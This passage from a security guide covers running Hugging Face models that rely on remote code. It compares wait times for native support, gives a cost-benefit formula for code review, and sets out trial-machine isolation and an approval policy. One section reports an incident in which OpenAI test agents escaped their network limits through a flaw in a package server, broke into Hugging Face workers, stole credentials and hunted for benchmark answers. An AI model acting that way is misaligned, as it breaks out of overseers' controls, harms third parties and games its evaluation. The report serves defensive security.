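Few official pages give both a model's publication date and the date of native support. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V3* (2025) gives both, and they are 91 days apart. For other models, GitHub's numbering gives a minimum wait. GitHub numbers proposed changes in the order people open them, and the release of July 15, 2026 includes proposal 47347, which added the Inkling model. Any proposal with a lower number was therefore already open on that date.

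| Model | Library | Start of the wait | Support released or added | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | vLLM | Release day | Release day | 0 |
| Muse Glimmer | Transformers | August 10, 2026 | August 10, 2026 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Transformers | April 24, 2026 | Around May 2, 2026 | About 8 |
| HyperCLOVAX Vision V2 | Transformers | Proposed by July 15, 2026 | September 30, 2026 | At least 77 |
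| NemotronH Omni | Transformers | Proposed by July 15, 2026 | September 30, 2026 | At least 77 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Transformers | December 27, 2024 | March 28, 2025 | 91 |
| Molmo2 | Transformers | Proposed by July 15, 2026 | October 15, 2026 | At least 92 |
| Unlimited OCR | Transformers | Proposed by July 15, 2026 | October 15, 2026 | At least 92 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Transformers | Public by March 27, 2026 | July 3, 2026 | At least 98 |
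| VibeVoice | Transformers | Proposed by late January 2026 | September 2026 | Over 220 |

The sample isn't random. It includes the two DeepSeek models and the two Kimi models because many companies want them, and Meta's Muse Glimmer because its release notes confirm that support arrived on the day of publication. The other five have the longest minimum waits found by the numbering method for versions 5.15.0 to 5.22.0. Their full waits were probably longer, because a proposal usually comes after a model's publication.

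The Kimi K2.5 row combines two sources. Hugging Face's *KimiK-2.5, KimiK-2.6, KimiK-2.7* (2026) gives the date of native support. The start date is the day OSV's record of a flaw in vLLM's Kimi K2.5 file became public, since the model must have been out by then. For VibeVoice, a speech model, the proposal has a lower number than one of the proposals listed in the notes for version 5.0.0.

Kimi K2.5 waited more than three months in 2026, so long waits for important models have not ended, although the two DeepSeek rows might suggest they have. Size doesn't explain the differences in waiting time, since Kimi K3 is far larger than VibeVoice. Demand and early cooperation from the publisher are more likely explanations. The table omits models that are still waiting, so it probably makes waits under the policy look shorter than they are.

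A company that needs to know when native support will arrive can look for an open request on GitHub. Hugging Face prioritizes requests with more activity, so adding a comment may help a little. The company will probably learn more by asking the model's publisher whether it is working with Hugging Face.

### Bugs in new native code

Native support can arrive before the code is fast or fully correct. Hugging Face lists several shortcomings in its DeepSeek-V3 code, including that it doesn't use the efficient form of DeepSeek's attention method and that it runs the model's experts in a loop. A company that waited 91 days for this version could test the model with it, but would probably have wanted an inference engine for heavy use.

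Later release notes show how long errors can last:

- Version 5.14.0 introduced Inkling on July 15, 2026, and a patch the next day repaired two of its problems. A fix to the way it normalizes embeddings followed on September 30, 11 weeks after the first release.
- In August, Hugging Face repaired Kimi K2.5 code that had swapped an image's height and width, 38 days after adding the model.
- A correction to DeepSeek-V4's normalization appeared in the notes for October 15, more than five months after the model first had native support.

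The model could still load despite any of these bugs, so a company should compare the native version with the publisher's code before using it, as it would for a vendored copy. If the model takes images as input, the test should include some that aren't square, which would probably have exposed the swapped height and width. If the company doesn't need the model urgently, it can easily let other users find such errors by waiting for one or two more releases.

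### Kimi K3 and the trust flag in vLLM

vLLM supported Kimi K3 on the day the weights came out, but its published command still includes `--trust-remote-code`. The announcement doesn't explain which file needs the flag.

The model's architecture is an unlikely reason, because vLLM has its own code for K3's attention, experts and memory management. The prompt format is also unlikely. Most models come with a text template that arranges the conversation, but K3 uses a Python program that builds the token sequence directly. vLLM has its own version of this program.

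That leaves the configuration class, the tokenizer and the image processor. The tokenizer is the best guess, since the conversion by prince-canuma began with a custom one from the publisher, and a custom tokenizer was also the likely reason for the flag in Kimi K2.6's commands. A company can narrow it down by downloading one commit and trying each part separately:

```python
from transformers import AutoConfig, AutoProcessor, AutoTokenizer

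for loader in (AutoConfig, AutoTokenizer, AutoProcessor):
    try:
        loader.from_pretrained("/models/kimi-k3", trust_remote_code=False)
        print(loader.__name__, "loads without remote code")
    except Exception as error:
        print(loader.__name__, "failed:", error)
```

A failure here shows what Transformers lacks. vLLM has its own configuration classes for some models, so the final test is to start vLLM without `--trust-remote-code`. If only the tokenizer fails, the company can convert it or copy its code into an internal codebase, and keep the flag off.

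vLLM also recommends an optional second, smaller model that drafts several tokens at a time for K3 to check, which roughly triples the speed for a single user. The smaller model comes from a different repository, `Inferact/Kimi-K3-DSpark`, so the company has to check that repository for Python files too.

Support can also differ between libraries. Version 5.17.0 of Transformers added Kimi Linear, an earlier Moonshot design with the same main attention method as K3, but K3 isn't among the new models listed for versions 5.14.0 to 5.22.0. A team that serves K3 with vLLM may therefore need custom code only for the tokenizer, while a colleague who wants to train it further with Transformers would need custom code for the whole architecture. It's safest to record support separately for each library and component.

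Release-day support may not suit a company's own systems either. At launch, K3 worked only in vLLM's ready-made container images, which included unreleased versions of other packages. A company that builds its own images from approved releases would have had to wait longer or make an exception.

### Switching to the native version

When support arrives, the company has to make sure that the native code actually runs. Upgrading the library isn't enough, because a trust flag left on can still select the repository's Python, and a registered in-house class takes precedence over the library's own. A safe order is:

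1. Upgrade on a test machine to a version that includes the architecture and meets the security minimum.
2. Remove the trust flag from scripts, start commands and environment variables, and set it to `False` wherever a call accepts it.
3. Remove the code that registers any in-house copy, and uninstall its vLLM plugin.
4. Start a new Python process, load the model and check where each class comes from.
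5. Compare the outputs with the saved reference outputs, then measure speed and memory use.
6. Move the new version to production and cancel the old exception.

For the fourth step, a short script is enough:

```python
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM, AutoTokenizer

path = "/models/river-clean"
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(path, trust_remote_code=False)
tokenizer = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(path, trust_remote_code=False)

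for part in (model, model.config, tokenizer):
    source = type(part).__module__
    print(source)
    assert source.startswith("transformers.")
```

Native classes have names that begin with `transformers.`, and the dot distinguishes them from classes loaded from a model repository, whose names begin with `transformers_modules.`. Names in the in-house copy from the earlier example would begin with `company_models.`. The check needs a new process because an earlier load can leave another class registered in memory. Models that read images need the same check for their processor.

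The native version of a model may organize its weights differently from the publisher's version. For example, the publisher might store the query, key and value layers separately, while the native class combines them into one. Transformers 5 can convert the weights when it loads the model and reverse the conversion when it saves it. It keeps a list of conversions for each architecture, and each entry specifies the original weights, the operation and the result.

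The original checkpoint should therefore load without manual conversion. Checkpoints or adapters that staff saved with the in-house class are riskier, because their layer names may not match the ones Hugging Face planned for. Someone should load each of these and read any warnings about missing or unused weights before the company deletes the old code. Archiving that code for a few weeks lets the company go back to it if the native version turns out to be wrong.

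### Architectures that never arrive

Some models will never get native support. Hugging Face says it often adopts popular hub-first models, which suggests it leaves out many unpopular ones. Its library supported over 400 architectures in December 2025, and it had been adding one to three models a week for five years. A specialized model from a small laboratory may have only a few hundred users, and maintaining its code for years would be a poor use of Hugging Face's time.

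For these models, a rule to wait amounts to a refusal, and staff should be able to learn this before they plan a project around such a model. The rule could set a decision date, perhaps 60 days after the request. If support hasn't arrived by then and isn't visibly close, the company chooses another model, vendors the code or declines the request.

The company could also write the contribution itself. This takes more work than an in-house copy because the code has to meet Hugging Face's standards, but Hugging Face then shares the maintenance. The company may still need its own copy in the meantime, since some proposals in the table took months to reach a release.

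### What native code adds to security

Native code has vulnerabilities too. The flaws that let code run with the flag off were all in established libraries, and the 2026 release notes contain more examples. Version 5.14.0 began rejecting a configuration value that could point outside the model's folder. Version 5.16.0, released on August 26, added ESMFold2, a model that predicts protein shapes. A patch released the same day pinned a kernel for it "for security reasons", which shows that a native architecture can still depend on code from outside the library.

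Native support still has practical advantages. The publisher can no longer change the code by uploading a new file, and neither can someone who takes over the publisher's account. Many more people also run the library's version. Transformers gets more than 3 million installs a day, though automated builds must account for many of them. Some users compare its results with those of other implementations and report the differences.

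This extra scrutiny mostly comes after the release, so a company that values it gets little on release day. When Hugging Face prepares a model in private, outsiders may have no chance to read the code beforehand, and the code isn't always easy to find in the public record. The change linked to EmbeddingGemma 2, a Google model, is titled "Smthn smthn", and the one for MiniCPM-OCR is titled "Feat test".

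The tests continue after a model joins the library. Hugging Face runs many of them every day on GPUs, and its notes for September and October list dozens of repairs to models whose outputs had changed. A Python file in a model repository rarely gets this attention, so a user may be the first to notice if an upgrade breaks it.

The clearest advantage of native support is that users can more easily learn about flaws and fix them. A serious flaw in Transformers or vLLM normally gets a public advisory that lists the affected versions, so an ordinary scanner can find the machines that need an update. A flaw in one publisher's `modeling_*.py` file may get no advisory, so the company would have to find the fix in the publisher's commits.

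## Weighing review effort against delayed access

Reviewing a model's code takes engineers' time, while waiting for native support means weeks without the model. Whether review is worth the time depends mainly on how long the wait would be and how much the company would gain from having the model sooner. A short calculation is enough to decide the easy cases, and in the others it shows which estimates could change the decision.

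### A break-even rule

Early access through review pays when

$$(W-R)\,v > C+U+L.$$

The left side is the value of the days gained, and the right side is what they cost.

| Term | Meaning | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| $W$ | Calendar days until a release has native support | A guess, unless someone has announced a date |
| $R$ | Calendar days from request to approval | An estimate from the company's earlier reviews |
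| $v$ | Value of each day of earlier access | A guess by the team that wants the model |
| $C$ | Labor cost of the review | An estimate from the number of lines |
| $U$ | Labor cost of upkeep until native support arrives | An estimate, though one library upgrade can upset it |
| $L$ | Added expected loss from harm that the review misses | A guess, and the weakest number here |

The value per day, $v$, is the new model's advantage over the best model the company can already use. It is easy to exaggerate by counting everything the new model can do. If a natively supported model does the job almost as well, $v$ may be close to zero.

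$R$ measures calendar days and $C$ measures labor. A review that requires three days of work may take three weeks if the only reviewer is busy. Once $R$ reaches $W$, the company gains no days of access, so the review can't be worth the labor, however valuable the model is.

### An 8-day wait and a 157-day wait

The dollar amounts in these examples are made up. An engineer costs $1,000 a day, one person reviews the code in three days, and upkeep takes one day a month. $L$ is zero for now.

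DeepSeek-V4 had native support in Transformers after about 8 days. With so short a wait there is no upkeep, so the review pays if

$$(8-3)\,v > 3{,}000,$$

or if each day of earlier access is worth more than $600. That is nearly five hours of an engineer's time every day, which few models would save a small team.

A wait of 157 days falls between the minimum waits for Kimi K2.5 and VibeVoice. It adds five days of upkeep:

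$$(157-3)\,v > 3{,}000+5{,}000.$$

The break-even value is now about $52 a day, or 25 minutes of an engineer's time. If two people each spend three days on the review, the break-even values rise to $1,200 and $71.

Usually nobody knows $W$ when a model comes out, so the company may prefer to hold off for 8 days and see. Suppose that support arrives on day 8 with probability $s$, and otherwise takes months. Holding off saves the $3,000 review with probability $s$. It costs five days of access if support arrives, and eight if it doesn't, because the review then starts eight days late. Holding off is better when

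$$3{,}000\,s > 5sv + 8(1-s)v.$$

This is true if $v$ is below $231 when support is 50% likely, or below $509 when support is 90% likely. A team that values the model at $1,000 a day should start the review at once in either case, as long as $L$ is zero.

### When the expected loss changes the answer

One way to estimate the added loss is

$$L = q\,m\,D,$$

where $q$ is the chance that the code is hostile, $m$ is the chance that the review misses it, and $D$ is the damage that follows. Strictly, the company should subtract the same kind of loss for native code, which can also contain an attack. Leaving this out makes $L$ a little too high.

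Nobody has measured $q$. The scans by Siddiq and colleagues didn't establish how many repositories were malicious, and the experiments with human reviewers were too small and hurried to give a reliable $m$. The table assumes that reviewers miss half of all attacks and that a successful one costs $2 million.

| Chance that the code is hostile | Added expected loss | Break-even per day, 8-day wait | Break-even per day, 157-day wait |
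|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $600 | $52 |
| 1 in 500 | $2,000 | $1,000 | $65 |
| 1 in 50 | $20,000 | $4,600 | $182 |
| 1 in 5 | $200,000 | $40,600 | $1,351 |

For the team that values access at $1,000 a day, the formula recommends waiting 8 days instead of reviewing the code if the chance that it is hostile exceeds 1 in 500. If the wait is 157 days, the threshold rises to about 1 in 7. No sensible reviewer would approve code with a 1 in 7 chance of being hostile, so the formula alone is too permissive for long waits. A company that a $2 million loss would bankrupt should also be more cautious than a calculation based on averages suggests.

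When the wait would be short, the decision depends on a probability that nobody can estimate to within a factor of ten. This uncertainty is a good reason to wait whenever support seems close, unless the model is extremely valuable.

The company has more control over $D$ than over $q$. At a 1 in 50 chance of hostile code, a review that misses a quarter of attacks instead of half lowers the break-even values from $4,600 and $182 to $2,600 and $117. Moving the model to a machine where an attack would cost only $20,000 to clean up lowers them to $640 and $53, even with the weaker review. The move works for attacks on the machine but does much less against a backdoor that makes the model give false answers, since the company will act on those answers wherever the model runs.

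### One approval for many checkpoints

Review takes less effort per model when many models use the same code. Developers often train an existing model further or compress it, then publish the result with the original Python files. Siddiq and colleagues found that custom-code repositories on the five hubs they studied averaged about 1.5 Python files that could run during loading, so there is usually little to compare with code already reviewed.

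The company can approve files by their SHA-256 hashes instead of approving each repository separately. Suppose 20 checkpoints share the code from the three-day review, and checking each one costs $50. The total, including the review, is $4,000, or $200 per checkpoint. A variant that arrives after the review costs only the $50 check, which equals the cost of an 8-day wait at about $6 a day.

This script compares a new download with the approved folder without importing either:

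```python
import hashlib
from pathlib import Path

def code_files(folder):
    root = Path(folder)
    return {
        str(p.relative_to(root)): hashlib.sha256(p.read_bytes()).hexdigest()
        for p in root.rglob("*.py")
    }

if code_files("/incoming/river-medical") != code_files("/approved/river"):
    raise SystemExit("The code differs from the approved files.")
```

A check that compares file names as well as contents rejects an extra file such as `None.py` and catches an attacker's altered copy of a popular model. Python can also import compiled files, so the download job should reject unexpected file types.

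Matching hashes prove only that these files are the same. The approval can still fail in several ways:

- The code that runs may be somewhere else. If `auto_map` names another repository, the Python in the folder can match perfectly and never run. The job should require the same `auto_map` entries as in the approved copy, all pointing to local files.
- New settings can change what approved code does. A file that passes a setting to `eval`, or uses it as a file path, is only as safe as the setting. For a variant of the same size, `config.json` should be nearly identical to the approved one, so a person can look at each difference.
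- The weights are different. Code that adds a stored vector to the model's calculations does nothing if the vector is all zeros, but another checkpoint can fill it with other numbers. The reviewer should note any such feature in the approval.
- The files may change after the check, as in the race that Zaban and Shani found in Diffusers. The server should load the same read-only copy that the script examined.

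Even a harmless edit by the publisher, such as correcting a comment, changes the hash, so somebody has to spend a few minutes comparing the versions. That inconvenience is worth accepting because the alternative is using a script to classify edits as harmless.

### Trying a model in isolation first

A company can also try a model before reviewing it, on an isolated machine that holds nothing worth stealing. This makes sense because many candidates won't be worth keeping. Suppose a trial takes half an engineer-day and one model in four is good enough. At the prices above, trying four models and reviewing one costs $5,000, while reviewing all four first costs $12,000.

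The trial machine has to meet four conditions.

The trial machine should hold no credentials. In the cloud, deleting saved passwords and access tokens isn't enough, because any program on the machine can usually request temporary credentials from a metadata service at an internal address. Microsoft describes an attack in which a compromised package in an AI container contacted this service 86 seconds after installation. The request looked routine because AI containers often have legitimate reasons to make it. The trial machine should therefore have no cloud role attached, and its network rules should block the metadata address.

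**The trial machine has no outbound network access.** A separate machine downloads the chosen commit without importing anything, and the trial machine receives the files on a read-only disk. The trial machine's image should already contain every package the model needs, because reaching a package server would also require network access.

The trial runs on a disposable machine, which someone deletes afterward along with its disks. If the machine were reused for the next model, code from one repository could tamper with another's test, and if it were turned into a shared server, any hidden changes would remain on it.

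Testers use public or invented inputs instead of production data. The results have to leave the machine, and code with access to customer records could hide those records in them. An engineer should export results as plain text or safetensors and never let an AI agent treat that text as instructions.

The network should log every connection it blocks. Hugging Face's own libraries may try to contact the hub, so the tester should turn on offline mode first to keep the log readable. After that, an unexplained attempt to reach an outside address is reason enough to reject the model.

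A trial can show whether the model is useful enough to justify a review, but a trial with no suspicious behavior doesn't count as approval. Malicious code can check for a network connection and do nothing if there isn't one, and a hidden trigger may never appear among the test inputs.

### Containers with GPU access

Many teams would use a container for the trial. A container separates a program's files and processes from the rest of the host computer, but it shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. Containers that use NVIDIA GPUs typically also depend on the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, host software that connects the GPU to each container as it starts. A flaw in the kernel or the toolkit can break the separation.

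*CVE-2026-24260* (Lutra Security, July 1, 2026) records a recent example, a race condition in the toolkit. The toolkit checked something and then used it a moment later, so an attacker who changed it in between could run code, gain privileges or alter data. The flaw scores 8.5, on the assumption that the attack is difficult but the damage can extend beyond the toolkit. It isn't clear from the record whether Python inside an ordinary container could trigger the race, but a security team would be unwise to rule it out.

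The flaw affects toolkit versions up to 1.19.0 and versions up to 26.3.1 of the GPU Operator, NVIDIA's software for managing GPUs on clusters. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists no workaround that meets the company's standards, so the remaining option is to upgrade to 1.19.1. Amazon released the fix for its own version of Linux on July 20, according to AWS's *ALAS2023NVIDIA-2026-297* (2026), so customers who rely on Amazon's packages waited 19 days after the flaw became public.

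An earlier flaw in the same toolkit, CVE-2025-23266, was worse, with a severity score of 9.0. Wiz found that a malicious container could gain full control of the host because of how the toolkit handled hooks, which are programs that run while a container starts. A company that builds its own container images and adds only the model's files is probably less exposed, because the attack begins with a malicious image.

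A virtual machine is a stronger boundary than a container because it has its own kernel. The host can assign a whole GPU to it, and the container toolkit then runs inside the virtual machine. Code that escapes the container reaches only a machine that the company is about to delete. Virtual machines have flaws too, and assigning a whole GPU to one trial is wasteful for a small model. The company can instead do the first load of such a model on a machine without a GPU. The Python still runs during the import, and slow answers don't matter much because the test mainly checks whether the code does anything strange.

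### The July 2026 breach at Hugging Face

In July 2026, during a test by OpenAI, AI agents broke into Hugging Face through a server that read untrusted files and also had access to valuable credentials.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part on July 21. Its staff had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well AI systems find and exploit software flaws, and had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype. Their test environment had no direct internet access, but they could install software through Artifactory, a package server on OpenAI's network that could reach the internet.

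The agents used that permitted path to reach the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, then looked for the benchmark's solutions on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from those 198.

Hugging Face automatically processes uploaded datasets on servers called workers. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026), a malicious dataset ran code on a worker through both a dataset loader that ran remote code and a template injection, in which the worker evaluated text from the dataset's settings as a template containing instructions.

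Hugging Face later corrected part of this in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The summary, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), shows that the loader flaw leaked files but only the template injection ran code. The loader flaw involved HDF5, a scientific data format in which one file can refer to another for its contents. The worker followed such a reference to its own disk and returned what it found, including passwords and tokens.

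OpenAI gives the sequence in its technical report:

1. On July 10, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents.
2. On July 11, an agent uploaded a dataset that exposed a worker's secrets. Later that day, another dataset ran commands on a worker through the template flaw.
3. The agents eventually ran code on 41 workers and gained full control of at least one of the underlying machines. They collected temporary cloud credentials from the metadata service.
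4. On July 12, they used stolen credentials to move into several of Hugging Face's clusters, or groups of connected servers. Getting there from the first worker took less than 13 hours.
5. By July 13, they had credentials for Hugging Face's private network, its code repositories and its staff messaging system. They changed one private code repository, but the change never reached a release.

The agents downloaded four private code repositories. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appeared to contain benchmark challenges and solutions. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or published packages. It closed the two flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials and tightened the rules for what could run on its clusters. Because the intrusion happened over a weekend, Hugging Face also changed its alerts to reach someone within minutes on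 any day.

The breach is good evidence of what can happen when untrusted files reach a machine with useful credentials, because most of the damage came after the first command ran. The agents could have done much less from a worker with no secrets, no metadata access and no route to other clusters. Because the breach involved datasets rather than model loading, it doesn't show how often modeling code is hostile.

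Some of Hugging Face's controls worked. Anzenna, a security vendor, notes that the workers' cloud role couldn't change anything in the cloud account and that a central database accepted connections only from listed addresses. The failures included access to the metadata service and a shared credential with administrator rights. Anzenna is an outsider, but its assessment is consistent with the two companies' accounts.

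OpenAI's experience shows the risk of allowing even one exception to isolation. Access to a package server, Artifactory, seemed reasonable, but the agents found several flaws in it. OpenAI then moved all work in that environment into small virtual machines, removed Artifactory and at first blocked every outbound connection. Most hostile model repositories won't contain anything as capable as those agents, but OpenAI expects other models, including open ones, to reach similar abilities soon. The security of a trial machine therefore shouldn't depend on attackers being less capable.

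Alerts are useful only if somebody acts on them. OpenAI's monitoring flagged strange network activity on June 27, two weeks before the breach, but the staff on call let the test continue.

### A graded policy

A company can combine these options by applying looser rules to machines where an attack would do less harm. The deadlines and expiry dates below are starting points and have not been shown to be optimal.

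| Where the model runs | What may run | Who approves | Decision due | Approval expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptops | Native code only | Nobody; no exceptions | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Disposable trial machines | Unreviewed code at a fixed commit | Research lead | 1 working day | 14 days |
| Research cluster | Reviewed code at a fixed commit, in isolation | Model engineer and security engineer | 5 working days | 90 days |
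| Production | Native code, or a reviewed in-house copy with the flag off | Both engineers and the service's owner | 10 working days | 180 days |

Laptops get the strictest rule because they hold personal access tokens and are hard to monitor. People who want to try something new can have a trial machine within a day, which should remove most of the temptation to get around the ban. The research cluster can use the trust flag for approved models, but production can't, so an approved model without native support needs an in-house copy of its code to run there.

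The written policy should name a person and a deputy in place of each job title. Otherwise a request can sit in a shared inbox while each team assumes the other is reading it. Nobody may approve their own request. If a deadline passes, the request goes to a named manager, who has two more working days to decide. A lack of response never counts as approval, because an overloaded reviewer would then approve requests by default.

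The request form can include the numbers for the break-even rule. Here is an invented example for the research cluster:

```yaml
model: river
purpose: summarize support tickets
best_model_already_allowed: NAME
value_per_day: 300       # guess: saves 2.4 engineer-hours
expected_wait_days: 60   # guess: open proposal, no release date
review_calendar_days: 5
review_cost: 3000
upkeep_cost: 2000
added_expected_loss: 2000  # guess
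```

Fifty-five days at $300 a day are worth $16,500, and the costs come to $7,000, so the review is worthwhile. It would still be worthwhile if the estimates were fairly far off. If support arrived after 30 days instead of 60 and upkeep fell to $1,000, the benefit would be $7,500 and the cost $6,000. A request should wait if its benefit exceeds its cost only under the requester's most optimistic estimates.

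A model that passes this calculation is worth reviewing, but the reviewers can still reject its code. The company would then have spent the $3,000 without gaining access.

An exception ends on its expiry date or 30 days after native support appears in a release, whichever comes first. To renew it, the owner checks whether native support is available, whether the publisher has fixed any bugs and whether the company still uses the model. If the code and its environment haven't changed, the renewal should take an hour or two. After two renewals, the owner should have to explain why the company hasn't contributed the architecture to a library or switched to another model.

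Any one approver should be able to suspend an exception immediately, and restoring it should require agreement from everyone who approved it. A mistaken suspension means losing access for a day or two. OpenAI's decision to let its test run after the June alert shows why the person on duty shouldn't need to be certain before stopping something.

A company that plans to analyze suspicious code with AI should test a suitable model beforehand. When Hugging Face tried to study the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked its requests, and it had to use an open model on its own servers.

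### A small team and a regulated firm

A five-person startup may have nobody who can review modeling code. In that case, it should delete the policy's exceptions for the research cluster and production, and keep only the rules that native code can run anywhere and unreviewed code can run only on disposable machines. One person can prepare a standard trial machine with no cloud role and no outbound network, so that nobody has to remember the settings. A second person should confirm that the machine meets the conditions before its first use.

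The startup could also hire a reviewer. Suppose a consultant charges $2,000 a day, can start in ten days, and needs three days for the review and five for later upkeep. An 8-day wait would be over before the consultant started. For a 157-day wait, the startup would pay $16,000 to get access 144 days earlier, so the review breaks even if earlier access is worth about $111 a day. That may well be worth paying for a model at the center of the product, but rarely for one that somebody just wants to try.

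The startup could also pay a hosting company to run the model. This keeps the modeling code off the startup's machines, but the host receives the startup's data, and the startup has to trust the host to keep its customers separate from one another.

The small team is most likely to break the policy by turning a successful trial into a product. A rented server used for a good demonstration on Friday can easily be serving customers on Monday, still running the unreviewed code. Automatically deleting the server after 14 days helps, as does keeping customer data off it from the start.

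A bank has reviewers, but it also has more to lose and a slower process. Suppose its review takes ten engineer-days spread over 30 calendar days, upkeep takes another five engineer-days at the same $1,000 daily rate, and the added expected loss is $20,000. If native support is 157 days away, the bank gets 127 days of early access, which must be worth more than $276 a day to justify the review. If native support is 8 days away, the review isn't worthwhile, because support would arrive about three weeks before approval. The bank should therefore find out the likely wait before it assigns a reviewer.

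The ten-day deadline for production would probably not work at such a firm. The firm could allow 30 calendar days but still require an answer within two days on whether the review will start, so that the team can plan around a refusal. It should apply the production rules to any research cluster that holds customer records, whatever its name, and keep expired approvals so that it can later show who accepted which code.

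The ban on production data in trials would be the bank's hardest condition to meet. A model that reads loan documents may do well on invented ones and badly on real scans with stamps and handwriting. If invented documents can't show whether the model works well enough, the bank should finish the review before using real ones, even though it will then reject some of the models it reviews.
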